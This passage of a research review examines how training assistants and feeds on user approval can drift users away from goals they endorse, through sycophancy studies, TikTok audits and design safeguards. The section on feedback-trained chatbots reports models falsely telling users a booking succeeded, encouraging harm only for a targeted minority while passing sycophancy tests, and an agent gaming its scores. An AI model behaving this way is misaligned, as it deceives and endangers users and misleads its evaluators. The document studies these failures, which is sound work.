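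These results show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The examples are tiny, and the model assumes that the designer already knows how a person's preferences will change. The model also cannot directly represent a meta-preference. This is a serious omission for Alice, who began by telling the assistant which of her future preferences to ignore. Carroll and colleagues accept that adding meta-preferences could help identify legitimate influence. They are also cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose goals change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

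A recommender that maximises clicks over time is close to the real-time objective. A chatbot trained on ratings is closer to the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a good rating by being useful, but also by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out something unwelcome.

### Language models trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model learns directly from its users' ratings. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing the users.

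In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. A third chatbot learned to agree with its users' political views, however extreme.

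The fourth setting came closest to changing the user. Undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. This raised its ratings because the researchers had designed the experiment so that users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this design is unrealistic. The chatbot also changed only what users did, and the experiment didn't follow them long enough to show a change in what they valued.

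In the most worrying result, only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users rewarded harmful encouragement, yet it learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage only them. It behaved properly with everyone else. The model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively. A shopping assistant could similarly learn to press expensive options only on people who never check their bank balance, and its average behaviour would look fine.

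The remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful even as its scores on standard tests improved. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking chatbot from reporting false successes, but the chatbot began talking people out of their trips instead. Cursor's coding agent similarly found a new way to avoid bad scores after engineers blocked the first.

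These experiments support only part of the theory about horizons. The conversations lasted one or two turns, so most of the harmful behaviour was rewarded almost at once. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They suspect their training method was too weak to find longer strategies. The other main limits are that no real people took part and that the models date from 2024, although larger models from another family, Gemma-2, gave similar results.

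### Why approval favours agreement

The more recent *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a small bias in people's ratings can become a large bias in a model. Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper examines when this method makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

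In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user gets one reward and every answer that corrects the user gets another. Their formula then reduces to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a chatbot agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time and the gap is 1. Training raises that rate to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2. Each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7, and the same kind of repeated multiplication shrank Nora's thrift weight.

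The effect of training also depends on how often the chatbot agreed beforehand. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise that to just under 3%. When a model almost always gives the right answer, training has little agreement to amplify.

Real answers vary, so the full result compares the average of e^(β × reward) for agreeing answers with the average for corrections. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average. Because the exponential gives so much weight to very high rewards, a few agreeing answers with such rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections usually score better. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up.

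The researchers trace the bias to the people who rate answers. Training amplifies a preference for agreement but doesn't create one, so a chatbot whose raters reliably rewarded accuracy would not drift in this way. They also derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it.

Nora's purchases rarely involve a factual error, since paying £6 for an earlier dinner doesn't depend on a false belief. But the main theorem covers any behaviour that someone can score, including approving of whatever the user is about to buy. If people give better ratings to an assistant that says "good choice", training will make it say that more often. This can happen even if the user never changes and training considers only one answer at a time.

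### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI met this problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

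The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI's early assessment covered several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

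The update's automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. A company that judged Nora's assistant by her acceptance rate could make the same mistake.

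OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials went well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

That is a sensible response to flattery, which people may tire of. It doesn't solve the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe, because Alice was satisfied in the long term. Training an assistant to maximise satisfaction over many months would remove some of the reward for flattering people, but it might add a reward for making them easier to satisfy.

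### What agreement does to people

Sycophancy matters more to user drift if it influences people, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested with 2,405 Americans in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

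In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the person's actions and another to disapprove of them. People who talked to the first version felt about 25% more strongly that they had been right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute.

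People also rated the agreeable version's answers more highly, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it. Training on approval would favour agreement if people prefer it, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this preference could create a feedback loop. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

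The experiments had no neutral comparison, so the difference between the groups includes any effect of a disapproving chatbot. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation. The finding about dependence is based on whether people said they would return, and the researchers did not check whether they did. Someone who feels less inclined to apologise just after a conversation may still value the friendship as much as before, so these results are better evidence of distorted judgement than of changed goals.

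People may not notice when an assistant's agreement harms them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students new to machine learning used two chatbots to find errors in computer models. One chatbot went along with their misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable one, yet they rated the two equally helpful, and 71% noticed no difference. The study is small, but it shows why better ratings from users may not solve the problem, since people can't mark an assistant down for harm they haven't noticed.

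### Users who regret what they did

The largest study of regret comes mainly from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

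Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

About 270 conversations in the sample, or 0.018%, showed signs that a person had already acted against their own values. Typically, someone had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. People said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is probably an underestimate, since someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot.

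Measuring regret also misses the people whose views have changed most. Sharma and colleagues found signs of lasting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Most of these people expressed continued belief rather than regret, even after some had ended relationships or lost money. They are in Bob's position and would probably rate the assistant well. The study confirmed no cases of someone adopting values that weren't their own, but it could detect one only if the person recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation.

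In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained on these ratings without other safeguards would risk rewarding the potential for harm that the study was trying to detect. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the more disempowering response. They don't assume that users are always mistaken, since some people may like to hand over decisions.

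Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that companies should offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. They suggest rewarding an assistant for outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. They admit this is difficult because the outcomes arrive late, companies rarely observe them, and it is hard to tell which conversations caused them. Training therefore tends to rely on ratings and engagement, which are immediate and plentiful.

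Rewarding low regret would help the people who wished they hadn't sent Claude's messages. It could make things worse for someone like Alice, because an assistant can reduce her regret either by giving better advice or by persuading her that there is nothing to regret. Progress towards a goal is a safer measure if the user recorded the goal beforehand, but then the company needs a way to update that goal without creating reward lock-in.

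### Keeping a rule over many sessions

These studies all concern approval of answers, and none checks whether a personal assistant keeps to a budget or privacy rule while the user repeatedly accepts offers that break it. The closest test is *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether assistants ask about users' lasting rules before they need them. The researchers invented 20 users with a total of 284 rules for shopping, travel, scheduling and other everyday tasks. One user, for example, avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it.

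Each of eight leading models helped every user through an average of 28 sessions, in which it could ask about such rules. It then had to act alone, for example by answering an invitation while the user was offline. The models made the right decision in only 15.0% to 23.7% of cases, compared with 82.5% to 96.7% when the researchers gave them the relevant rule. Instructing the models to ask questions closed at most 15.5% of this gap, mainly because they rarely asked about the right things.

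The higher figures are encouraging for Nora, who stated her rules at the start, because they suggest that a current assistant will usually follow an instruction in front of it. But the researchers supplied the rule just before a single decision, with no history of choices that contradicted it. Wu and colleagues compare their test with 12 others. Some of these measure whether an assistant follows a preference through a long conversation or across sessions, but nothing in the comparison suggests that any of them tests whether an assistant still follows a stated rule after the user has spent months accepting choices that contradict it.

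Such a test would be fairly easy to build with simulated users. They would all set the same monthly limit on delivery charges. Over the next 30 sessions, half would accept offers that broke the limit and half would accept only offers within it. Every user would then place the same order and go offline. If the assistant spent more for the first group, their acceptances would have overridden the limit.

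A second experiment could test whether training rewards an assistant for changing its users. Researchers could reward one copy of an assistant for getting its next suggestion accepted and another for all the acceptances it gets over a year. Both would train on simulated users, some with fixed tastes and some whose tastes suggestions could shift. Theory predicts that the second copy would learn to push fast delivery mainly on the users whose tastes could shift, even if that meant more refusals at first.

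## Can users correct the drift themselves?

Users can push a system back towards what they endorse, but the correction often doesn't last once they return to their old behaviour. Suppose Nora notices that her assistant rarely mentions free delivery any more. She can turn down fast deliveries until it adjusts, or she can tell it what she wants with a button or a written instruction. People have tried all of these methods on social media feeds, and most of the evidence comes from there.

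### Skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

TikTok infers people's interests partly from how long they watch each video. A user who wants less of something can skip it or mark it "Not Interested", which appears in the share menu or after a long press. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using automated accounts on simulated phones.

Their main method was to clone accounts. They recorded the messages an account sent to TikTok about what it had watched, then sent matching messages from new accounts that had watched nothing. In a check with four clones, TikTok offered each one an amount of cooking content statistically indistinguishable from what it offered the original. The researchers could therefore give several accounts the same viewing history, make each behave differently, and compare their feeds.

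They studied cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Every run had three phases of 200 videos.

1. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then scrolled through its feed, watching anything on the topic and skipping everything else.
2. Clones of that account signalled disinterest. Some skipped every video, and others marked each video on the topic "Not Interested".
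3. Half of the clones carried on as before. The other half went back to watching videos on the topic.

TikTok's recommendations quickly reflected an account's declared interest. In the first phase, videos on that topic made up 44.5% of those shown for cooking, 44.5% for betting and 38% for fitness. For an account with no declared interest, the shares were 8.5%, 1.5% and 1.5%.

Skipping a topic and marking it "Not Interested" both reduced its share of the feed. In a separate test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that used "Not Interested". The last figure was close to that for an account with no history. In the fifteen main runs, "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

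In the third phase, one account in each pair went back to watching the topic while its twin kept signalling disinterest. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse whenever the first account received significantly more of the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
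| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after the user skipped it and in 5 of 15 after the user pressed the button. Five runs are too few to say much about how the topics differ.

A relapse is sometimes what the user wants. Someone who tires of cooking videos in spring and takes up cooking again in autumn wants the videos back, and a feed that couldn't change would create reward lock-in. Someone who has given up betting and watches a few betting videos on a bad evening probably doesn't want more of them, even though the watching looks the same.

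Suppose Nora resets thrift to 0.5 in the settings, but the assistant keeps counting acceptances as it did in the worked example. The new weight falls as fast as the first one did, because she has corrected the weight but not the rule that lowered it. This matters a lot for a goal that the user acts on only now and then, because her ordinary week contains more lapses than corrections.

She could also try to keep the weight at 0.5 through her behaviour alone. Under that rule, she would have to accept thrifty and convenient suggestions at the same rate, which means turning down two of every three fast deliveries she now accepts. Someone with the self-control to do that would need little help from the assistant to save money.

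Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would see the same effects. Their accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything or followed anyone. They were also more persistent than most people would be and didn't replace the unwanted topic with a new interest, though doing so might have made the change last longer. TikTok may have changed its algorithm since. Some users complain that "Not Interested" does nothing, and the researchers point out that a statistically significant drop can still fall well short of what a user expected.

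### How far ahead a user has to plan

A user who turns something down gives up whatever enjoyment it offered. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when that sacrifice is worthwhile. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. A reflective self decides whether to start listening, and an impulsive self decides how long to continue, much as in the two-self model of media use. The person listens for longer when the singer is playing, so an algorithm that maximises listening time favours the singer.

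The algorithm estimates what kind of listener it has and revises that estimate after each response, so the listener can steer it. In game theory terms, the listener "leads" by settling on a pattern of accepting and refusing, and the algorithm then does whatever gets the most listening time from people who behave that way.

Suppose the singer holds the listener for ten songs and calm music for five. The algorithm earns more from calm music only if the listener refuses the singer more than half the time. Refusing earns the listener nothing at that moment, but it can bring better recommendations later. Let the value of calm music be b, the value of the singer be a, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the listener cares about each step compared with the one before. If a single refusal is enough to show the algorithm what kind of listener this is, the two choices are worth:

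always accept the singer = a + γa + γ²a + … = a ÷ (1 − γ)

refuse once, then get calm music = 0 + γb + γ²b + … = γb ÷ (1 − γ)

Refusing is better when γ is greater than a ÷ b. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that the listener takes into account. The condition becomes:

horizon needed = b ÷ (b − a)

If calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer 8, the listener has to look more than five steps ahead to see a benefit in rejecting the singer. A listener who doesn't look that far ahead will accept the singer every time, and the algorithm will keep playing the singer. Shirali describes this as the algorithm aligning the user with its own objective.

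Now suppose the platform adds a small button for showing disinterest, which costs the listener some effort, c. The listener can press it and still play the singer just under half the time. That step is now worth something, and the horizon needed falls to:

horizon needed with a button = (b − (k × a − c)) ÷ (b − a)

Here k is the time the listener keeps listening to calm music divided by the time they keep listening to the singer. In this example, k = 0.5. The table uses invented values, with b = 10 and c = 1.

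| Value of the singer | Horizon needed without a button | Horizon needed with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 steps | 1.7 steps |
| 8 | 5 steps | 3.5 steps |
| 9.5 | 20 steps | 12.5 steps |

The button helps most in the last row, but that row also shows why thrift is hard to protect. When the tempting option is only slightly worse than the better one, each refusal brings a small gain, so refusing seems worthwhile only if the user looks far ahead. Nora orders groceries five evenings a week, so looking 20 steps ahead would mean thinking about four weeks of deliveries at seven in the evening to make a decision about £6.

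The formula also gives a reason to keep such buttons easy to reach, because a higher c lengthens the horizon again. To reach TikTok's "Not Interested" button, users have to long-press or open the share menu.

But pressing the button isn't enough by itself. An algorithm that maximises listening time would keep playing the singer to someone who pressed the button and then always listened. In Shirali's model, the button works because it identifies a person who will also refuse often. If Nora told an assistant built to maximise acceptances that she wanted to save, and then accepted every fast delivery, it would have no reason to change.

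How much foresight a user needs also depends on what other users want. If enough listeners want calm music, the algorithm offers it from the start, and none of them has to plan ahead. The users who have to plan ahead are those whose goals are unusual on the platform.

Shirali's results are mathematical, and they assume that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The model also assumes that the reflective self always decides whether to engage, but Nora often makes that decision when she is tired and hungry. The burden on someone like her is probably heavier than in the model.

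### Users who train their feeds

Many people already try to steer recommendation systems. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a simple music player and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone in both sessions.

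Among the 657 people in the final analysis, the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second group 6.4. The researchers had also promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end. Those people gave 3.8 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped more songs within five seconds, apparently to give the system more to learn from.

Some of them described doing this deliberately. One participant, who loved punk and wanted more of it, gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others said they browsed in private mode, kept separate accounts, or avoided liking a song they enjoyed in case the system played them nothing else. It is less clear how common this is outside the laboratory. Cen and colleagues classed around 20% of participants as definitely strategising in their own use of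 platforms, 42% as not strategising, and the rest as unclear. Another version of the paper puts the definite group at nearly half. The large unclear group may account for some of the difference.

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. They found that people sometimes use ordinary actions, such as clicking or skipping, as a deliberate signal to the app, which they call intentional implicit feedback. People used buttons such as "Not interested" mainly to remove unsuitable posts or make the feed more relevant. When they wanted more variety, they often relied on clicks and skips instead, such as by skipping videos they would normally enjoy.

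These studies show that people understand their choices have consequences and are willing to adjust those choices. But a thumbs-up in a music player is easy to give, whereas Nora could send the equivalent message only by waiting a day for her groceries. People also act on their own theories of how a feed works, and those theories can be wrong. Judging by the audit, someone who keeps skipping cooking videos on TikTok has usually picked the weaker method.

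When users accept suggestions strategically, their choices also become harder to interpret. If Nora accepts a discount on coffee she doesn't need, just to keep getting money-saving suggestions, the assistant may infer that she wants more coffee. It could interpret her choice correctly only if it recognised that she was trying to influence its later suggestions.

### The reminder that kept people awake

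Reminders seem a gentler remedy, since the user only has to stop and think. But a reminder in a feed is also content, and people's responses to it become training data. For example, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign for a social good that changed what users saw long after it ended.

For a sleep campaign, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly messages, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the group eligible for the boost.

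During the campaign, that group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of them received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the estimated increase in late-night use among people who received one because of the campaign was much larger, at 93%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use in the whole group was still 3.6% higher.

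*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* attributes this to what the recommender learned. It had underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and collected little evidence to correct the estimate. Changing recommendations also has a downside, so the system leaves them as they are when the evidence is weak. The researchers call this range of weak evidence an inaction zone. The reminders exposed users to celebrities they would not otherwise have seen, and these users' responses were informative enough to move the system out of the inaction zone. It then went on recommending related videos after the boost had ended.

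A neglected goal could be stuck at a low weight in the same way. If Nora's assistant hardly ever suggests anything thrifty, an occasional acceptance may be too little evidence to raise the weight it gives thrift. A burst of thrifty suggestions might then raise it more than the same number spread over a year, provided she accepted some of them.

Several findings support the explanation:

- People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. were unaffected, as were people's habits of watching live streams, which the campaign's boost didn't touch.
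- The mix of videos in the feed changed and stayed changed. In the eight weeks afterwards, the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, while news, cars and books lost ground.
- The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds before the campaign.

The increase could have had other causes. If the videos had simply been novel or persuasive, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminders themselves. A more serious possibility is that the celebrities made people want more celebrity content. However, people became more likely to watch what the platform showed them in almost every category, and the size of this change was not significantly related to how closely a category was connected to celebrities. The campaign might also have made people fonder of the platform in general. The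 lack of any change in live-stream viewing counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Other parts of the evidence are less clear. The share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than gaming. The account predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The tests also don't clearly rule out another explanation. The platform ranks videos partly by time of day, so people who had started staying up later might have seen a different mix even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them.

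Whatever the mechanism, the campaign failed at its stated aim. Nobody asked the users whether they wanted to sleep earlier, so we don't know how many would also have considered the extra viewing a failure. The result doesn't show that all prompts backfire. The daily limits in *Digital Addiction* reduced phone use, but people had set those limits themselves, whereas the sleep reminder was one more video in an endless feed.

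### Telling the system in words

Plain-language instructions avoid some of these problems, because users don't have to show a preference through their behavior and hope that the system infers it correctly. Several platforms now accept such instructions. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) describes a tool that shows users an AI-written summary of their interests and lets them boost, mute or add topics. Threads, a text-based app from the same company, followed in February 2026 with "Dear Algo", which let people make requests in public posts. According to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), Threads added a version called "Your Algo" in June. The same article presents such tools as a way for companies to increase engagement, so companies may not offer them for goals that would reduce it.

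Topic controls are also a poor fit for a goal like thrift. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) reported that when Instagram extended its tool to the main feed, users could adjust topics but could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) found that later experiments also left some of users' biggest requests unanswered. Nora wants the assistant to apply thrift as a standard to groceries, flights and everything else, and she can't express that through a control that only accepts topics.

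Requests can also expire too soon. *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that a request on Threads lasts one, three or seven days. That suits someone who wants baseball posts during a tournament, and it avoids holding people to wishes they have outgrown. But Nora would have to renew a request for thrift at least 52 times a year, and she wanted an assistant partly because she doesn't think about thrift every week.

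*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (October 2026) addresses this more directly. It suggests keeping a log of everything a user has asked for in plain language. Users could edit old instructions and press "up" or "down" beside each one if the feed had corrected too little or too much. The proposal is partly meant to help people who habitually engage with content they consider low-quality and then get more of it. With such a log, Nora could see in September what she had asked for in March and decide whether she still wanted it.

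There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) notes that most existing controls are for removing harmful content, although newer tools, especially on the network Bluesky, let people build feeds around what they want to see. Social Media Today, a trade publication, expects few people to use Instagram's manual controls, but this is an opinion, not a measurement. No independent test of the new plain-language controls seems to have appeared. The closest is *Curating your Feed* (2026), a registered experiment running from July 2026 to the end of 2027, which will teach and encourage Instagram users to curate their own feeds.

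In the European Union, users of the largest online platforms can choose a feed that isn't based on profiling them, because the Digital Services Act requires these platforms to offer at least one. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors had checked such controls. EY, Meta's auditor, confirmed that Facebook users could find and change their preferred option, and its report on Instagram was nearly identical. But EY overlooked how users experience the controls. Research suggests that a control has little effect if people don't understand it or can't see that it has changed anything, so a platform could pass this kind of audit even if almost nobody switched feeds.

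For Nora, the equivalent would be a list that ignored her history and sorted deliveries by price. What she accepted on tired evenings would no longer affect the list, but it would also stop accounting for her dislike of mushrooms, and she might soon go back to the personalised list. She could still check an unpersonalised list before booking a holiday, to see which cheaper options her assistant had left out.

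## Which design safeguards protect endorsed goals?

Endorsed goals are safest when the user can edit the assistant's stored record of them and the assistant doesn't change that record based on what the user accepts. Designers can also use surveys, ratings collected after the outcome is known, and limits on how much a system may change its users. Some of these safeguards have improved large platforms by the platforms' own measures, but no experiment seems to have tested whether any of them protects a goal that people endorse but seldom act on.

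### Repairing the worked example

In the worked example, Nora endorses thrift at a weight of 0.5 but accepts only 20% of thrift suggestions, compared with 60% of convenience suggestions. The table shows the weight on thrift after each update.

| Repair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Offer thrift at least 20% of the time | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
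| Count acceptances per offer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average the declared weight with the acceptance share | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Keep the declared weight whatever she accepts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The guaranteed minimum of thrifty suggestions lets the assistant keep measuring how often Nora accepts them. Out of every hundred suggestions, she accepts 4 of the 20 thrifty ones and 48 of the 80 convenient ones, so thrift makes up about 8% of the suggestions she accepts. She would still see four thrifty suggestions a week, so the assistant would soon detect the change if she lost her job and began accepting them. But until something changes in her life, the assistant gives thrift very little weight.

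Counting acceptances per offer removes the feedback loop and leaves thrift at half the weight she endorses. Averaging does a little better. If w is the current weight, thrift's share of acceptances is w ÷ (3 − 2w), because she accepts thrift suggestions at a third of the rate for convenience. The update is then:

new weight = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × w ÷ (3 − 2w)

The weight on thrift, w, settles at 0.317, where 2w² − 3w + 0.75 = 0. This value depends on how much the designer lets the declaration count in each update. If the declaration counted for nine-tenths, the weight would settle at 0.47, and if it counted for one-tenth, at 0.07.

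More acceptance data wouldn't recover the endorsed weight. Suppose another user, Omar, accepts suggestions at the same rates as Nora but thinks thrift should have a weight of 0.1. Any rule that uses only acceptances must give them the same weight, so it will be wrong for at least one of them, however many suggestions they see. The missing information has to come from another source, and most of the safeguards below are ways of getting it.

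The last repair works only because someone decided in advance that 0.5 was right. If Omar had typed the same instruction as Nora without meaning it, the rule would give him 0.5 as well.

### Declared goals as limits

A designer can make the assistant treat a declared goal as a fixed limit instead of a weight that shifts with what the user accepts. Nora pays £6 for fast delivery about 17 times a month, which comes to about £104 a month. If she set a limit of £36, the assistant could book six paid deliveries and would have to find free slots for the rest. It could still use her acceptances to work out which six evenings mattered most to her, but they would not change the limit.

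Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a general version of this safeguard. They describe preferences as layered, with short-term wants at the bottom, then practical goals, then commitments tied to a person's identity, and values at the top. Their system tries to improve the user's well-being using only policies that meet certain constraints. One constraint caps the total disagreement between the layers over time. An assistant that kept setting Nora's wish for a quick dinner against her wish to be careful with money would eventually exceed the cap. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and Kanwal and Tran haven't tested it on people.

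The models in *Ask Now, Use Later* usually followed a rule in their context, but a limit can still fail to protect what the user cares about. "Keep spending down" needs a number before it can work as a limit, and people may accept whatever number the set-up screen suggests. Spending can also shift to purchases the limit doesn't cover. If the assistant capped delivery charges but was still rewarded when the user accepted its suggestions, it might learn to suggest takeaways on evenings when it could no longer suggest fast delivery.

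The more basic problem is that few people set limits at all. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms and several universities. Most platforms said that only a few percent of users touched any ranking control other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform had increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by prompting people or making the controls easier to find.

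Neither of Meta's figures measures how many people actually wanted the counts hidden. For an assistant, the gap between them means that a safeguard that users have to find in a settings menu will protect almost nobody, while one switched on for everyone will restrict some people who never asked for it. Asking every user to set a budget at set-up, with the amount left blank, would partly avoid both problems.

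### Surveys

Platforms have tested surveys more than any other safeguard. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Once someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, the app may ask, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Kuaishou asks on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the questions get a click, so it receives less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

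There are so few answers that clicks and watch time would outweigh them in ordinary training. The engineers therefore gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which behavioural data can't overwrite, and used those parameters to adjust the main ranking. This is like storing Nora's declared weight separately from her acceptances. In a seven-day randomised test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent in both parts.

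Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger gains from asking viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the company's earlier rules of thumb identified a true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

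These results show that a few survey answers can improve a system that has billions of clicks. Neither company asked about endorsed goals, so the results don't show that surveys protect them. Li and colleagues say they wanted their question to capture the immediate experience of a video, unlike questionnaires about people's values. Nora could say every evening that she was satisfied with her delivery and still want the monthly total to be lower.

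The choice of question also depends on what a company wants. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a large social media platform, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. The Meta researchers favour the last question because it best predicts whether people return the next day. That makes sense if the aim is to keep users, but people who feel hooked and wish they weren't could also truthfully answer "very likely".

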